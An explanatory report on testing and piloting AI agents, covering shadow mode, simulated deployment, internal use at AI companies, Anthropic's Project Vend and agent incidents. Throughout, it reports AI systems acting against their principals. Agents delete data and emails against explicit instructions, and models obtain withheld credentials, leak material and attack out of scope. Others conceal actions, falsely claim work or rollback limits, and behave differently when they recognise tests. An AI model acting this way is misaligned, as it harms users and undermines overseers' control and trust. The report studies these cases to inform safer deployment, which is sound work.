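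A retailer can still apply an easier lesson from Angell and colleagues, which is to test more than one wording of a request. They had a second model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. They also successfully forecast the risk from unseen wordings, but this test was fairly easy because rephrasings of the same request could appear in both the sample and the set used to check the forecast.

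### What shadow mode measures

Shadow mode, in which the agent only records what it would have done, solves much of the sample-size problem. The agent can read all 2,000 daily requests without putting any money at risk, so it reaches 30,000 in 15 working days. The retailer also avoids a hand-picked sample, because the agent sees real requests in their real proportions.

The trial scores the agent's proposed decision on each request, usually by comparing it with the clerk's, but agreement is a flawed measure of correctness. If the two disagree on 4% of requests, some of those will be the clerk's mistakes, and the other 96% may include mistakes that both made. A fairer score would come from a senior clerk who judges every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements without knowing who made which decision.

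In shadow mode the agent only proposes actions, so the trial can't show what those actions would lead to. Customers don't reply to them, and the order record doesn't change until a clerk acts. If the agent proposes a refund that is never issued, the record won't show it, so the retailer can't tell whether the agent would have noticed that refund before issuing another. Shadow mode is therefore most likely to miss problems that build up over many steps.

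There is some evidence that shadow runs catch failures that sandbox tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* tried successive software upgrades on a simulated robot arm, and shadow runs revealed 40% of the upgrade faults that sandbox tests alone had missed. The arm's tasks and surroundings were also simulated, so the percentage may be quite different for an office agent.

The largest published test of a related method is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They count various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often each will occur after release, then compare the forecast with what happens. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

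The method correctly predicted whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 92% of cases where the rate changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its advantage appeared when rates changed, which is when a forecast is most useful.

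The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. If the replay had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, because the replay used the previous month's conversations and users' requests had since changed.

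Test conditions are harder to match to live use when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original conversation, and giving an untested model access to the live versions would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. When that model was given the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, another model could tell real runs from simulated ones no better than chance. Without those aids, the judging model picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The result with the aids is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the agent will make the same mistakes in live use.

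Some failures appear only when an agent does real work with real permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models seldom classify the replays as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of the replayed ones. It seemed to recognize the conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py.

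A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about whether it is being tested while it works. In about 27% of runs in a set of tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of unwanted goals), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of conversations in real use.

The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. OpenAI accepts that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and points to its own o3 model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one group of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. (Interfering with a model's internals could have other effects, so not all of the 8% necessarily reflects how it behaves in real use.)

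When Anthropic replayed one of its 2026 break-ins with stronger hints that the target was real, Mythos 5's output mentioned that possibility far more often, but the model acted much as before. A model's remarks about whether it is being tested are therefore a poor guide to how much to discount a result.

The retailer can mostly address this by making the test data realistic. Test customers should have ordinary names, not labels like "Test Customer 14", and their complaints should vary in length and neatness. Real past requests, with names and addresses replaced, contain fewer signs of a test than newly written ones. The retailer can then compare the agent's error rate in the sandbox with its rate on similar requests in shadow mode. A large gap would be a warning even if it were unclear whether test recognition or some other difference had caused it.

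### Results belong to a configuration

A trial tests a particular version of a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software. If the retailer or its supplier changes any of these, even during the pilot, the earlier results may no longer apply.

After the July 2026 escape, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside the scope of a hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that replacing the simple instructions it gives research models with its production instructions and harness can cut such attacks more than a hundredfold. It is hard to draw a more precise conclusion from this result. OpenAI's report describes the production set-up as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the harness together, so the separate effect of each is unknown, and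 the report gives no underlying attack rates. If half of all runs with the research set-up led to attacks, a hundredfold drop would still leave attacks in one run in 200.

A frightening result from a laboratory's stripped-down test may greatly overstate the danger from the product a retailer buys. A reassuring result from the product may no longer hold if the retailer replaces the standard instructions with its own or connects the model to different software. Even the setting for how long the model may reason can matter. In OpenAI's hacking tests, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised message exchange.

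The choice of model also makes a large difference. When Angell and colleagues put each harmful request to a model 10,000 times, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, with Phi-4 at 27.1%. With one answer per request, Llama-3.2-1B responded harmfully to 16.6%, about ten times the rate of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, so models that share a name can behave very differently. A pilot with one of these models would be weak evidence about a rollout with another, even if nothing else changed. All five were small models answering questions, so the percentages don't show how often an agent would mishandle refunds.

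A model can know the rules and still break them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes hacking exercises in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. The people running a pilot therefore have to check what the agent did, even when it describes the policy well in its reasoning.

### What real work adds to a benchmark

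A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring, which makes models easy to compare. But its tasks may not be the ones an organisation needs done, and its scores may not reflect what the organisation's staff would accept. In a pilot, the people who depend on the work can judge it themselves.

A single score can also hide how bad a failure is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives the example of two coding agents, one that fails through a minor syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of code. An evaluation that counts only successes gives both the same score. In a pilot, the team would hear about the second failure because somebody would lose a day's work.

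Developers can also use what happens in real work to write better tests. OpenAI turned the failures it saw in limited internal use into new tests, and found that improving its model's results on them made it behave more safely in live use.

The retailer can have experienced clerks grade a few dozen complete cases, including the messages to customers, by the standard they would apply to a new colleague. Models used as judges tend to score their own output higher, so the agent's underlying model shouldn't be the only judge of its pilot.

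## How do AI companies try out new models on themselves?

Employees of AI companies use new models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, often for weeks before outsiders can try the models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, caused a few dozen significant incidents during its internal deployment. A safety review before that deployment had missed the most worrying behaviour.

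### From training to staff use

Companies start testing a model while it is still being trained, using saved snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model Mythos Preview and its testing, describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training records. An older Claude model summarised the records and rated how concerning each one was, and researchers read the summaries. Mythos Preview tried to get around its network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

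Next, a few teams try a snapshot. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on safety, calls this development access and reserves "broad deployment" for the stage when many teams use the model for normal work. At Anthropic, staff used to get a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They could immediately connect it to tools such as Claude Code, which lets a model edit files and run commands.

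Mythos Preview's abilities rose so sharply in training that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before allowing wider internal use. The review was meant to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against Anthropic from inside the company's own systems. Until it ended, only a small testing group could use the model and the agentic tools.

Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of employees' real coding requests and checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They ran an automated audit twice, once while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The staff combined the findings into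 one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

The model refused to help with the thefts, and the team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. But it also found that the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes made up steps and claimed to have done them. The team recommended going ahead, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

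After that, Anthropic relied heavily on automated monitoring, which searched records of the model's work for bad behaviour after the fact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of that July, lists such monitoring separately from measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its strongest reasoning models monitors all its standard internal coding agents. The monitoring model reads each agent's full conversation, reasoning and tool calls, and alerts people to actions that may violate company policy or the user's intent.

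### What the 24-hour review missed

One researcher asked Mythos Preview to end an evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended every similar job on the server, including all other users' jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. When another employee asked for help with code-related material, the model posted it on a public website against the employee's wishes. In several cases, the model obtained passwords or keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it. Early versions occasionally tried to hide what they had done, although the monitoring system found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts.

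Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The company admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Training records had shown loosely similar behaviour, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real work.

In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested long tasks hard enough. Its automated auditor was poor at imitating very long work sessions, and a small testing group could not reproduce the variety of work across a whole company. The 24-hour limit also pushed testers towards the most blatant failures.

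The worst behaviours were also rare. For example, the model sometimes shared confidential information with colleagues by putting it on a web page that outsiders could open. The monitoring system found this in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's outputs (0.0002%). By the rule of three, testers would need to check at least 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small pilot with outside partners led to no reports of serious incidents, but that is weak reassurance when the failures are this rare.

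Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date, but also as the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because staff trusted the model more, so they gave it harder tasks and wider access and checked on it less often. Suppose a new agent makes half as many serious mistakes as the old one, but its users let it work on systems where a mistake does ten times as much damage. The expected damage is then five times higher, though a company that tracked only the error rate would think its agents had become safer.

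Internal use helped Anthropic fix some of these problems. It adjusted the training several times in response to the incidents and added controls against accidentally sharing confidential pages. Nearly all the significant incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions. Even so, the most common staff complaint about the final version was that it kept going past obstacles when it should have waited for a person.

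Staff impressions were a less reliable measure of the model's benefits. In the first weeks, employees credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. After a closer look, Anthropic wrote, "Early claims of large AI-attributable wins have not held up," as quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*.

Anthropic plans to repeat the review for later models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools its staff use. It could also add a stage between the small testing group and the whole company. A few teams might use the model for ordinary work for a week or two, without giving it access to shared servers or public websites. As in the retailer's pilot with five clerks, problems in long tasks would have time to appear while the model could do less damage.

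### Why partners came before the public

During testing, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic reasoned that defenders could use this ability to repair software, but attackers could use it too if everyone had the model. So it gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allow only cybersecurity work. Anthropic announced this programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April, six weeks after wider internal use of the model began.

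Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model was what outsiders might do with it, not the staff incidents. The company made this decision separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, which did not require the restriction.

Limiting the number of users also did little to reduce the damage the model could do, since the partners maintain software that many other people depend on. Anthropic urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse, so safety still depended partly on how each partner set up its own trial.

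Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. Unlike a canary release, this gives the two groups different versions, so partners' experience with Mythos 5 provides little evidence of whether Fable 5's safeguards work.

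### Project Vend

Anthropic also ran a much more modest trial on its staff, called *Project Vend*, which it first described in June 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety company that had already tested models on a simulated vending business and wanted to see how the results carried over to a real one.

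The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the company's messaging system. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, its task was to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The customers and their money were real, but Claudius could not send real emails. Its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler and also restocked the shelves. The trial was therefore partly a pilot and partly a sandbox, and potential losses were limited to the price of some snacks and novelties.

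Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After a customer pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

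At the end of March 2025, Claudius began claiming to be human and said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees questioned this, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. The episode ended the next day, and Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered it.

Anthropic's follow-up that December, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, check suppliers' websites, and take payment before ordering. It still needed a person to make purchases. It was also instructed to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The snack shop expanded to New York and London because employees there felt left out.

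Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but it is hard to tell which change was responsible because Anthropic made many and kept adjusting the set-up. The company thinks that making Claudius follow procedures was among the most effective. It also reports that employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so Claudius may have done better partly because its customers pushed less. Results could improve in this way in any long pilot with the same small group of users, even if the agent got no better.

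Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all the revenue from a sale. Measuring only discounts would have made the manager look successful. The manager refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite its manager. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so one was a poor check on the other.

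People still had to step in. Claudius and its manager were about to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that another employee was now chief executive.

As the months passed, Anthropic employees made fewer attempts to trick Claudius, the AI agent running a shop in their office, and the company noticed that the shop had come to seem normal. Anthropic handed control of the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. Employees are convenient testers, but a company that relies on them may need to bring in new people once employees get used to the agent.

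### Which comes first, outside tests or staff use?

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Five companies took part, as Cumming (2025) reports in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. OpenAI answered "after", another company answered "before", and a third had finished only the outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal deployment.

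The companies' own rules for internal use varied just as much. One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal use, while another required the same effort as for an external release. OpenAI replied that models would need extra safeguards during development once they reached, or seemed likely to reach, the "Critical" capability level in its safety framework. It said it had no such model.

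In the 2026 index, OpenAI again answered "after" and one other company answered "before". The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. By then, OpenAI had become more concerned about internal deployment and said it becomes a risk worth considering when a model reaches "High" hacking ability, the level below "Critical". A model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research might succeed if it was also good at hacking.

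These answers come from the companies themselves and cover only outside tests. A company that answers "after" may still have done thorough tests of its own first. Waiting for outside tests could also delay staff use by weeks. Two companies in the 2026 survey gave their longest-serving outside tester between two and three weeks of continuous access, while Anthropic's staff started using its model after a 24-hour review.

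### Is internal use a risky deployment?

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research made an early case for treating internal use as a serious risk. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps only internally. These systems may have fewer safeguards than public products and more access to the company's computers. Their most valuable use is likely to be AI research.

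They worry most about a system that schemes. If a company unknowingly used one to automate its research, or even to replace its safety researchers, the system could gain resources and influence undetected. They also worry that a company could use its internal systems to gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before governments noticed.

Stix and colleagues proposed that companies test for scheming before any internal use and give staff different levels of access according to need. One new internal body would supervise deployment decisions, and another would carry out monitoring and reviews. Companies would also share safety information with some staff and government agencies, and work with governments to plan for emergencies. The argument was largely a forecast about highly advanced systems, and the researchers acknowledged that outsiders knew little about companies' internal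 use.

The Mythos Preview case has since shown that a model can damage its developer's work and leak material before any public release, and that a company can misjudge this risk even after a special review. But Anthropic found overeager attempts to complete tasks rather than the long-term scheming that Stix and colleagues feared.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. They argue that whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model among its staff, it should write a risk report explaining why internal use is safe. Rules in California, New York and the European Union already call for reports on internal use. Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, likewise argues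 in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to start internal use early, since a model that speeds up their research helps them build the next one. Internal use can also reveal safety problems that tests missed, before the public encounters them. The most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only when staff used it under monitoring, and Anthropic then trained later versions to behave better. Employees can report faults to the people who trained the model, and the company can quickly withdraw their access to it.

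In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a legal minimum waiting period before a developer can start using a new model internally, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. An auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as when a patched model was needed to stop one that was already causing harm. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, because annawang argues that a pause on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

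Ten days would allow much longer tests than 24 hours did, but the value of the wait would depend on the testing done during it. Anthropic's review fell short partly because its tests did not resemble long, varied, everyday work. If the rule counted such work as safety testing when people did it with restricted access and close monitoring, a company could still learn much of what it learns from internal use while delaying the riskiest part of that use.

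### How far outsiders can check

A company that tests a new model internally also decides how well the trial went. Anthropic began to publish its reasoning in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by its models to be very low but not fully negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that report. In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from misaligned agents inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

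METR then reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report in two parts. In the October part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought this was mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Material left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

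Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but not inspect the systems it described. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee would have. GovAI argues that the risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally, which testers can't see if they only work with the model from outside. It wants these assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

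The second part of METR's review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), covers the danger of AI greatly accelerating research. For this part, METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

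## How does a pilot become essential without a decision?

A pilot becomes essential once the organisation can no longer do the work without it, and nobody has to approve that change. People fix small inconveniences one at a time, and after a few months a business-critical workflow can depend on an agent that managers approved only for a trial.

The retailer can put a number on its dependence. Its forty clerks each handle 50 requests a day, just enough for the daily 2,000. If $N$ clerks remain and the retailer switches the agent off, the share of requests with nobody to handle them is

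$$1-\frac{50N}{2000}$$

That share is zero with forty clerks, 25% with thirty and 60% with sixteen.

### How the refund pilot grows

The refund agent begins in its approved limited rollout, with 2% of requests, a $50 limit and eight weeks to run.

Permissions are often the first thing to change. The agent starts with permission to read orders, write to customers and pay refunds. Some customers have lost their original card, so in week three a developer also lets the agent update card details. The agent can now send a refund to a fraudster's card, even though updating card details seems harmless by itself. Three permissions make three pairs that could interact badly, and eight make 28. Someone who reviews each of the five added permissions separately never considers the 25 new pairs. The retailer can watch for this by counting each week how many permissions the agent has outside its approved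 scope.

Clerks outside the pilot hear that the agent is quick and start forwarding it their dullest requests. By week six it handles 300 a day, or 15% of all requests. This adds risk and also spoils the trial's evidence, because the agent's requests are no longer a random sample. The warning sign is the number of users not on the approved list, or the share of requests that reach the agent outside the random 2%.

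Informal use of AI seems to be common. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, found that 40% of the companies it surveyed had bought an official language model subscription, while workers at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. MIT NANDA mostly approves of this, and observes that many of the strongest official deployments began with employees who had already been experimenting. Informal users can show an organisation where an agent is useful, but the organisation needs other evidence to judge whether the agent is safe to rely on.

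Other systems can come to depend on the agent too. The refund agent writes a short reason for each refund, such as "arrived broken". An analyst in the warehouse finds these notes and feeds them into a program that decides which suppliers to drop. Nobody has tested the notes, because the trial scored only whether the agent paid the right amount. Zhao and colleagues apply a strict rule to such cases, that evidence about one component can't be used to judge another. The retailer can count the accounts and programs that read the agent's output, and ask about any it doesn't recognise.

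Approval can turn into a habit. The retailer requires a clerk to approve refunds above $50. In the first week a clerk opens the order and takes two minutes, but after 500 correct proposals the clerk takes four seconds. Boston University's *Moving Beyond AI Pilots* (2026), an article promoting a business degree, points out that even "advisory" output shifts decisions because people tend to accept a recommendation once they have seen it. *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (Blake, 2026) reports that the consultancy Thoughtworks calls perfunctory approval steps "human in the loop theater". A falling median time per approval and a falling share of planted errors that clerks catch are better signs that they have stopped checking than a high approval rate, which could also mean that the agent is good.

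Some organisations drop the human check on purpose. In an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56% already let some changes go live on automated test results alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, and combining current practice with plans makes the figure harder to interpret.

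The agent becomes essential mainly because the retailer loses its old process. Clerks leave for other jobs, and their manager doesn't replace them because the queue is short. By month six, sixteen clerks remain and the agent handles 1,200 requests a day. If it stopped, the backlog would grow by 6,000 requests in a five-day week. Then the IT department notices that hardly anyone uses the old payment screen and retires it. The remaining clerks now pay refunds through the agent's queue, so switching the agent off would stop every refund, including those people decide themselves. The retailer could have seen this coming by tracking how many employees had completed a refund without the agent in the past month.

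Staff cuts caused by AI are still less common than managers expect. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, while 32% had expected this a year earlier. For the coming year, 39% expect it. But a fallback can disappear without layoffs, as it does at the retailer, or it may never have existed. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

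Written instructions might help new staff take the work back from the agent, but they may not exist. In *Getting past the pilot* (Oreskovic, 2026), Lashonda Anderson-Williams of the software company Salesforce says that many companies discover their workflows are poorly documented or not documented at all. Anderson-Williams gives this as a reason agents disappoint, but poor documentation also makes agents hard to remove. Once the experienced clerks have left, the agent's instructions may be the best remaining description of how the retailer pays refunds.

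The supplier may also replace the underlying model during the trial. In week two, the retailer could have returned 40 requests a day to the clerks while it repeated its tests, but in month six it has to use the new version while testing it. Each log entry should record the model version, so that the retailer can count how many requests a version handled before anyone tested it. Changing supplier gets harder too. A chief information officer told MIT NANDA that once a company has spent time training a system on its workflows, "the switching costs become prohibitive".

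Finally, temporary exemptions can stay in place after they are no longer needed. Before a holiday sale, the finance manager raises the $50 limit to $200 for one weekend, and nobody lowers it afterwards. The trial's end date also passes without anyone acting on it. The retailer should track how many exemptions are past their end date and how old the oldest one is. An exemption without an end date should count as overdue from its first day.

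This can happen without anyone being careless. Everyone involved was solving a real problem, and from a distance the result looks like success. In Zhao and colleagues' ranking of evidence, deployment shows that people use a system, but only a controlled comparison in live service shows that it improved outcomes. The retailer has plenty of evidence of use and no such comparison.

A supplier may also plan for the pilot to grow. MIT NANDA advises start-ups to begin in non-critical processes, show quick results, and then "scale into core workflows". That can be good for both sides, but what the customer sees as only a small trial may be the first step in the supplier's sales strategy. The customer has to set the decision points, because the supplier has little reason to.

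### Three incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. He had spent nine days with the agent building a web app for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

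The app was still under development, but the agent could reach the production database, the one in live use. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and no technical barrier enforced it. Afterwards, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had said a rollback wouldn't work. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered the database. Lemkin told Fortune that the mistake was relying on the agent's account of what had happened. Anyone running a trial can avoid that mistake by restoring a backup once before the agent touches live data.

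The second incident followed a proper test. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running an agent called OpenClaw on a computer at home and had tried it on a low-stakes test inbox. It did well for weeks, according to TechBriefly (2026). In February 2026 Yue connected it to a much larger main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

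According to Yue, the larger inbox filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. The software then compressed the earlier part of the session and lost the instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. All of these accounts rest on Yue's own posts.

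The test inbox had shown that the agent could sort a small amount of mail, but it couldn't reveal a failure that depended on volume. Allowing the agent to read mail but not delete it would have prevented deletions even if the software lost the instruction, and a way to stop the agent remotely would have limited the loss.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the third incident. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was disrupted for 13 hours, according to four people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second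 person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have had the same effect with any tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, and that no customer had asked about it. The Financial Times also reported a second disruption involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

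Both sides of the dispute say that the engineer's access was too broad, and Amazon has since made a second person's review mandatory for access to production systems. Neither side has published what tests Kiro passed before engineers used it there. Kiro requests authorisation before it acts by default, but this gives little protection if the person authorising it has too much access and nobody else checks.

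### Growth or a wrong setting?

The Kiro incident was a permissions error, and the access was wrong however many engineers used the agent. Amazon had decided to set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week and was tracking progress, so the agent was not spreading unnoticed. The target may have encouraged people to hand over more work.

Yue's trial did grow, but in one deliberate step, from a test inbox to a real one. The mistake was to treat good results in the test inbox as evidence about the real one. In Lemkin's case, an experiment came to hold data that mattered, and a missing barrier left the data exposed. None of these incidents shows the slow accumulation in the retailer's story. They show how much damage a single step can do. They came to light because something broke suddenly, whereas nobody has a reason to write about a pilot that becomes essential and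 keeps working.

The retailer can tell the two problems apart by comparing the agent's current access and use with the approved scope, and with those on its first day. If the excess was there from the start, someone set a permission wrongly, and the retailer can usually correct it at once. If the excess built up later, people may have arranged their work around it. Removing the permission to change card details would then leave some customers without refunds until clerks could take over those cases.

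### Most complaints are about pilots that stall

Managers more often complain that their agents don't get past the pilot stage. S&P Global (2025), Deloitte (2026), Gartner (2026) and McKinsey have all published large surveys on the subject. The details of S&P Global's sample come from CIO Dive (2025).

| Survey | Who answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | Over 1,000 people in North America and Europe | 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier |
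| Deloitte | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, August–September 2025 | 25% had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production |
| Gartner | 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million, January–April 2026 | 22% had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | 44% were scaling AI across the organisation |

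Gartner's figure is half of McKinsey's, although the surveys were only weeks apart. This is probably partly because Gartner counts organisations that have successfully scaled AI, while McKinsey counts those that are doing so. All four surveys rely on people describing their own organisations, and these headline figures cover all kinds of AI. For agents specifically, McKinsey found that 40% of large organisations and 22% of smaller ones were scaling them in at least one function. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), three-quarters of the business leaders surveyed said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had them doing meaningful live work.

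The best-known figure, MIT NANDA's claim that 95% of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI, is also the weakest. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses collected at conferences. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot and that, as Wiblin of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours points out, a quarter of those that ran one succeeded.

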